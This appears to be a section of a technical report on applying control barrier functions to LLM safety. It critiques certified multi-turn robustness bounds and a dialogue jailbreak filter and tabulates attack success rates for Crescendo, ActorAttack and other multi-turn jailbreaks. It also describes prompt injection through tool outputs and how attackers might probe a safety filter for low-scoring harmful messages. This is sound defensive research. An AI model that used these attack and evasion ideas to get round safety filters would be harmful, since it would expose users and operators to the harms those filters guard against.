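Suppose the passage is "The sky is" and the prompt is "In Paris". Under the definition, the model should continue "The sky is In Paris", but in the experiment it continues "In Paris The sky is". The prompt has changed the starting text instead of extending it. Bhargava and colleagues say in a footnote that both orders are reasonable and call the choice largely a design decision.

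The objection doesn't affect their measurements, and the definition is easy to repair by starting from an empty text and feeding in the prompt and then the passage as inputs. The difference between appending and prepending a token matters more for a barrier. Appending a token is a step of the system because it leaves the key-value cache of the earlier text unchanged. Prepending one changes the cache entries of everything after it, which no step of the system does. A proof that a conversation stays safe whatever the user appends therefore doesn't cover a change to the system prompt at the top.

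### Inputs that somebody else chooses

Control theory distinguishes inputs by who chooses them. For a control, it's enough that some permitted value keeps the system safe, whereas for a disturbance every permitted value must. A user chooses a message deliberately, but the safety mechanism doesn't choose it, so in a proof it counts as a disturbance.

The order of events also matters. A filter that reads each message before acting needs a safe response to that message, and the response can differ from one message to the next. A system prompt is set before the messages arrive, so the same prompt has to work for all of them. This second requirement is much harder to meet, although both are described with the same words, "control" and "disturbance".

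#### Input-to-state safety

Prajna and Jadbabaie's barrier condition must hold for every disturbance in a range fixed in advance. In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2018) work out how much of the guarantee still holds when a disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set. They assume that the controller computes an input k(x) but the machine receives k(x) + d, where d is the disturbance.

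Their first example shows how a disturbance can defeat a safe controller. The state is a single number with

dx/dt = −x + x²u,

and it is safe up to 2. With u = 0 it shrinks towards zero, so doing nothing is a safe controller. It remains safe if a constant disturbance of up to 0.5 adds to u. But if x starts at 2 and the disturbance is 1, x grows without limit, and it reaches infinity after about 0.7 units of time.

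The remedy is to add a term that pushes back hardest where the input has the strongest effect on h, which here gives u = −x². Then x never exceeds 2.25 if disturbances are at most 1. Kolathaya and Ames call a set input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set is forward invariant and the excess shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. They add that the notion is less interesting for unbounded disturbances, because the larger set then reaches far into the unsafe region.

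The same thing happens with steps. Suppose a disturbance can cost up to 0.1 at each step, so that the system only satisfies

h(next) ≥ 0.8·h(now) − 0.1.

From h = 1, the worst case runs 0.7, 0.46, 0.27, 0.11 and then just below zero, so the system can leave the safe set at the fifth step. After that, h can keep falling towards −0.5 but not past it, because 0.8 × (−0.5) − 0.1 = −0.5. The invariant set is therefore h ≥ −0.5. In general, the lower bound is −d/γ, where d is the most the disturbance can subtract from h in one step and γ is 0.2 here. As with the prediction errors discussed for BarrierSteer, a small γ makes the bound much lower.

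If the true safety margin is s and it must not go below zero, the designer can set h = s − 0.5. The controller then aims to keep s at 0.5 or more, and disturbances can push s below 0.5 but never below zero. This leaves the controller a smaller set of states to aim for, and no such set if no state has a margin above 0.5. A larger γ reduces this loss, but no γ helps if one disturbance can lower s by more than the maximum value of s.

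### What a bounded disturbance means for text

For a robot, a bounded disturbance might be a gust of at most 10 metres per second. Text has no natural unit for setting such a bound. The simplest choice is to allow every text, as a public chatbot does. The sentiment margin that Miyaoka and Inoue use as h lies between −1 and 1, and a user can move it from nearly 1 to nearly −1 with a single message, a drop larger than any possible margin.

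Whether an invariant set still exists then depends on which words h scores. If h scores the user's words as well as the model's, the user can make any conversation unsafe by typing something vile, so the invariant set is empty. If h scores only the replies and the software can always refuse, a safe conversation stays safe forever if the software refuses every message. For a model without such a filter, an invariant set can contain only conversations from which no series of messages can draw out a harmful reply. If a user can jailbreak the model from any point in a conversation, no such conversations exist.

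#### A few changed characters

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, bound the size of the disturbance. At each turn, the attacker may send any text within five character edits of a reference message. The state is an embedding of the whole conversation, and the result is a lower bound on the probability that all k turns stay safe.

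As with sampled tokens, the risk accumulates over turns. If each turn is safe with probability at least p in the worst case, the simplest lower bound on the probability that all k turns are safe is p^k. Liu and colleagues try to improve on this bound with a property they call safety persistence, which requires that, with probability at least β, each turn ends in a safe state whose distance from the unsafe region is at least 1 − α times the previous distance. This is the stepwise barrier condition with α in place of γ, except that it may fail with probability up to 1 − β. The bound then becomes β^k.

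The improvement they claim requires β to be greater than p, which can't happen. A turn that keeps its margin is also safe, so p, the worst-case probability of a safe turn, is at least β. In their results for Llama-2, β is 0.79 and p is 0.78, which is possible only because both are estimates. The theorem requires a minimum over every state and every permitted message, while the experiments use 100 samples for each of four clusters of conversations.

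The bounds are also low. The full method gives GPT-4o a bound of 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten, and gives Llama-2 0.36 and 0.13. In tests with Crescendo, an attack that moves from harmless questions to harmful ones in small steps, GPT-4o stayed safe through five turns in 78% of trials. Liu and colleagues state that the formal result doesn't cover Crescendo, because the attack changes the meaning of messages rather than a few characters.

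The number of character edits is a poor measure of danger. Deleting four characters turns "how not to start a fire" into "how to start a fire", while a polite rewording with the same meaning can be fifty edits away. An attacker who writes a message from scratch has no reference message to count edits from. Liu and colleagues say that a distance between sentence embeddings could replace edit distance if there were a way to certify a single turn under it.

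The other option is to allow only messages that a user might plausibly send at that point. This requires a definition of "plausibly", and an attacker may send messages that fall outside it.

### A barrier function for dialogue

Hu, Robey and Liu (2026) take this second option in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, which presents the most developed barrier that measures time in conversation turns. For each turn, they define a context set containing "all reasonable queries" given the conversation so far, and they require safety against every message in it. They call the message a control input, but requiring safety against every message treats it as a disturbance.

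#### The learned state

A pretrained sentence model turns each message and each reply into 768 numbers. A small neural network f then updates a state of the same size,

x(k) = f(x(k−1), message k),

starting from zero. A second network predicts the embedding of the reply from the state and the message, and both networks learn by reducing the error of that prediction. The state is thus a summary with a fixed size, which settles the problem of the growing text, but only as far as 768 numbers can hold what matters about a conversation.

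The update uses the user's messages but not the model's replies, so two conversations with the same user messages have the same state even if the model refuses in one and fully complies in the other. Hu and colleagues assume that replies to the same messages have consistent embeddings from run to run, but they test at a temperature of 0.7, where a model may refuse in one run and comply in the next.

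A third network scores the risk of sending a message u in state x. GPT-4o rated the training replies from 1 to 5, with 5 as unsafe, and the network predicts the probability of each rating. The score is

R(x, u) = probability of a 5 − probability of the likeliest safe rating.

The paper writes R as h, but its sign is opposite to that of the h in this report. If the network assigns a probability of 30% to a rating of 5 and 35% to the most likely safe rating, R is −0.05 and the message passes. The barrier function is the highest R over all messages in the context set, plus a threshold η. A state is safe if this sum is negative, meaning that no reasonable message would lead to a harmful reply.

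#### Theorem 4.2

The theorem concludes that the model is "invariantly safe" if two things hold at every turn:

1. In the present state, every message in the context set has R below −η.
2. Whichever of these messages the user sends, the same is true in the state that follows.

This is the ordinary invariance condition applied one turn ahead, and it is sound for the learned system. The proof then extends the result to the real system by assuming that a reply is safe whenever its predicted rating is "safe". That requires the risk network to be right about every message in the context set, and f to update the state correctly. The theorem is about three small networks, and it covers GPT-4o or Claude only as far as those networks predict their behavior.

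Hu and colleagues trained the networks on GPT-3.5's conversations and used them unchanged for every other model they tested. This is convenient in practice, but it makes the theorem harder to interpret as a statement about any particular model.

#### The corollary about the worst message

Nobody can search a context set that consists of all reasonable messages. The corollary avoids this search by assuming that the attacker's actual messages are the worst ones, meaning that each has the highest R in its own turn and leads to the state in which the attacker's next message has the highest R. Checking the actual messages is then supposed to be enough.

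Such a message may not exist, since the most harmful request now may be a bad way to prepare for the next one. The assumption is also risky because, if a user says "hello" and the message passes, this shows nothing about worse messages. The check is informative only against the strongest possible attacker.

Even with the assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the user can begin with A or B and continue with C or D, and the risk scores are these, with η = 0:

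| First message | R of the first message | R if C follows | R if D follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| B | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The attacker sends A and then C. A has the highest R in the first turn, C has the highest R after A, and A is the better preparation for C. All the assumptions hold and both messages pass, but a user who sends B and then D gets a harmful reply. The proof treats the worst follow-up to A as if it were the worst follow-up to every first message.

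#### The filter in practice

The deployed software computes R for the message that has just arrived and blocks it if R is −η or higher. It doesn't search for the worst message either. It is a classifier that takes the new message and a summary of the earlier ones as input. Since the software can block any message, it never gets stuck. If R were always right, every reply would be safe, and no invariance theorem would be needed to show it.

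But the theory did shape the training, which seems to have helped. One part of the training penalises a high R on the next turn as well as the current one, except near the end of an attack. Without this part, one attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 13.5% to 38.5%, and Crescendo's rose from 43% to 55.5%.

### Results of the dialogue filter

Hu and colleagues tested three attacks on 200 harmful goals from HarmBench. In ActorAttack, the attacker asks about people and things connected with the harmful goal, and in Opposite-day, the attacker asks how to prevent a harm and then asks for the reverse. The table gives attack success rates without and with the filter, and its last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that got a refusal.

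| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 60% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26% | 72.5% → 32.5% | 0.4% → 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% → 4% | 21.5% → 12% | 9.5% → 4.5% | 5.2% → 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% → 4% | 35% → 15% | 32.5% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% → 11% | 37% → 30% | 25% → 13.5% | 3.5% → 7.4% |

These are large reductions for a filter that has about 115 million parameters and does not use the model's internals. They still fall far short of invariance, since 30% of Crescendo attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded.

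The results depend heavily on η, which is 0.001 in the main experiments. Each score is a difference between two probabilities, and many scores in the conversations that the paper prints lie within a thousandth or two of zero. In one conversation, a user starts by asking about heist films and gradually moves towards asking for a robbery plan. The first message scores −0.557, the third −0.0010, and the sixth, which asks for the plan, 0.0002. At η = 0 only the sixth fails, while at η = 0.001 the third is already at the limit.

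This probably explains why the stricter setting blocks so much ordinary text. On MMLU, where a blocked question counts as a wrong answer, GPT-4o scored 87.0% without the filter, 85.1% at η = 0 and 62.7% at η = 0.001. But 48.5% of Crescendo attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded at η = 0. Hu and colleagues recommend 0.0005 as a compromise.

An adaptive attack raised Crescendo's success rate against the filtered GPT-3.5 from 43% to only 43.5%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack draws three versions of each message and sends the one with the highest R, which the filter is most likely to block. An attacker trying to get past the filter would look for harmful messages with a low R.

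#### An independent test

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tests the released filter with η = 0 on Llama-3.1-8B, against seven attacks and 120 harmful goals. It compares the filter with its own method, which trains the model to write out signs of manipulation and give both an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation before it answers.

| Attack | No defence | Barrier filter | TRACE |
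| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 19.2% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 14.2% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 20.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% | 14.5% |

The comparison favours TRACE somewhat, because its training data included five of the seven attacks, and a stricter η would have helped the filter. Still, the filter barely affected three of the attacks. Miah and colleagues conclude that the barrier transfers to some styles of attack and fails on others.

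The filter stopped nearly all ICON attacks, which were not in its training data, but Crescendo, which was, still succeeded 60% of the time, so familiarity with the attack doesn't explain the pattern. In the theorem's terms, the messages that got through were either outside the context set or ones on which the learned networks made errors. We can't tell which from the success rates, because nobody has written down which messages the context set contains.

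### Tool outputs and retrieved pages

An agent also reads text that neither it nor its user wrote, such as search results, emails and program output. In Pakniyat's hybrid model, this text arrives in a jump, with no limit on what it contains. A hostile author can plant instructions in the text for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection.

The jump caused by a tool result appears differently on each clock. On the depth clock, the result becomes part of the starting state of the next pass. On the token clock, it is a block of tokens that did not pass through any token filter. On the turn clock, it arrives within a single step. If a user sends one message and the agent then reads thirty web pages, a condition on the user's message does not constrain the pages, so the proof has to count each result as a separate step.

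The function h also has to measure the relevant kind of danger. A toxicity classifier would give "forward the last ten emails to this address" a good score because the request is neither rude nor violent, but whether it is dangerous depends on who wrote it and whether the model will obey.

Limiting the length of a tool result does little by itself to limit its influence on the model. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10^47 possible results of ten tokens. Bhargava and colleagues found that optimised prompts of at most ten tokens could make a model's top choice the word that came next in a Wikipedia passage at least 97% of the time. They could do the same for any of the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. These prompts stood at the start of the text and had to control only one token, but they show that ten tokens can strongly influence a model's output. A length limit does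 help keep earlier text in the context window. If the window holds 1,024 tokens and a safety instruction takes up 100, four results of at most 200 tokens each can't push the instruction out, provided that little else enters the text.

A format limit can give a real bound if it leaves only a short list of possible results. Suppose a weather tool may return only a whole number of degrees from −60 to 60. Before the call, the software can append each of the 121 possible results to the text and check that every resulting text is safe. This is the requirement that every outcome of the jump be safe. Three calls in a row give about 1.8 million combinations, which is still feasible to check with a fast classifier. But a single free-text field, such as a comment next to the temperature, removes the bound, even if the result still fits the required format.

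Free text can sometimes be reduced to such a format. For example, a separate model without tools could read a web page and return only "yes" or "no" to a fixed question. Instructions on a hostile page then can't reach the agent, but the page can still determine the answer, so the agent has to be safe after either one.

Limiting which sources an agent can read replaces a condition on the text with an assumption about people. If an agent reads only its company's manuals, the proof assumes that nobody with write access is hostile and that nobody has broken in. A digital signature can confirm who sent a page but not that the page is harmless. Limiting the agent to an inbox or a public wiki provides no bound, because anyone can write to it. The best case is a collection of, say, 500 pages that nobody can change, because the possible results then form a finite list and the software can check each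 page against the current text.

When none of these limits is available, the software can enforce a bound when the result arrives. It scores the text with the result added, and if h would fall too far, it adds a fixed error message instead. Only that message then has to be safe in advance, but the agent loses some pages it could have used. The bound is only as good as h, which now has to detect hostile instructions whose author may be testing new wordings against it.
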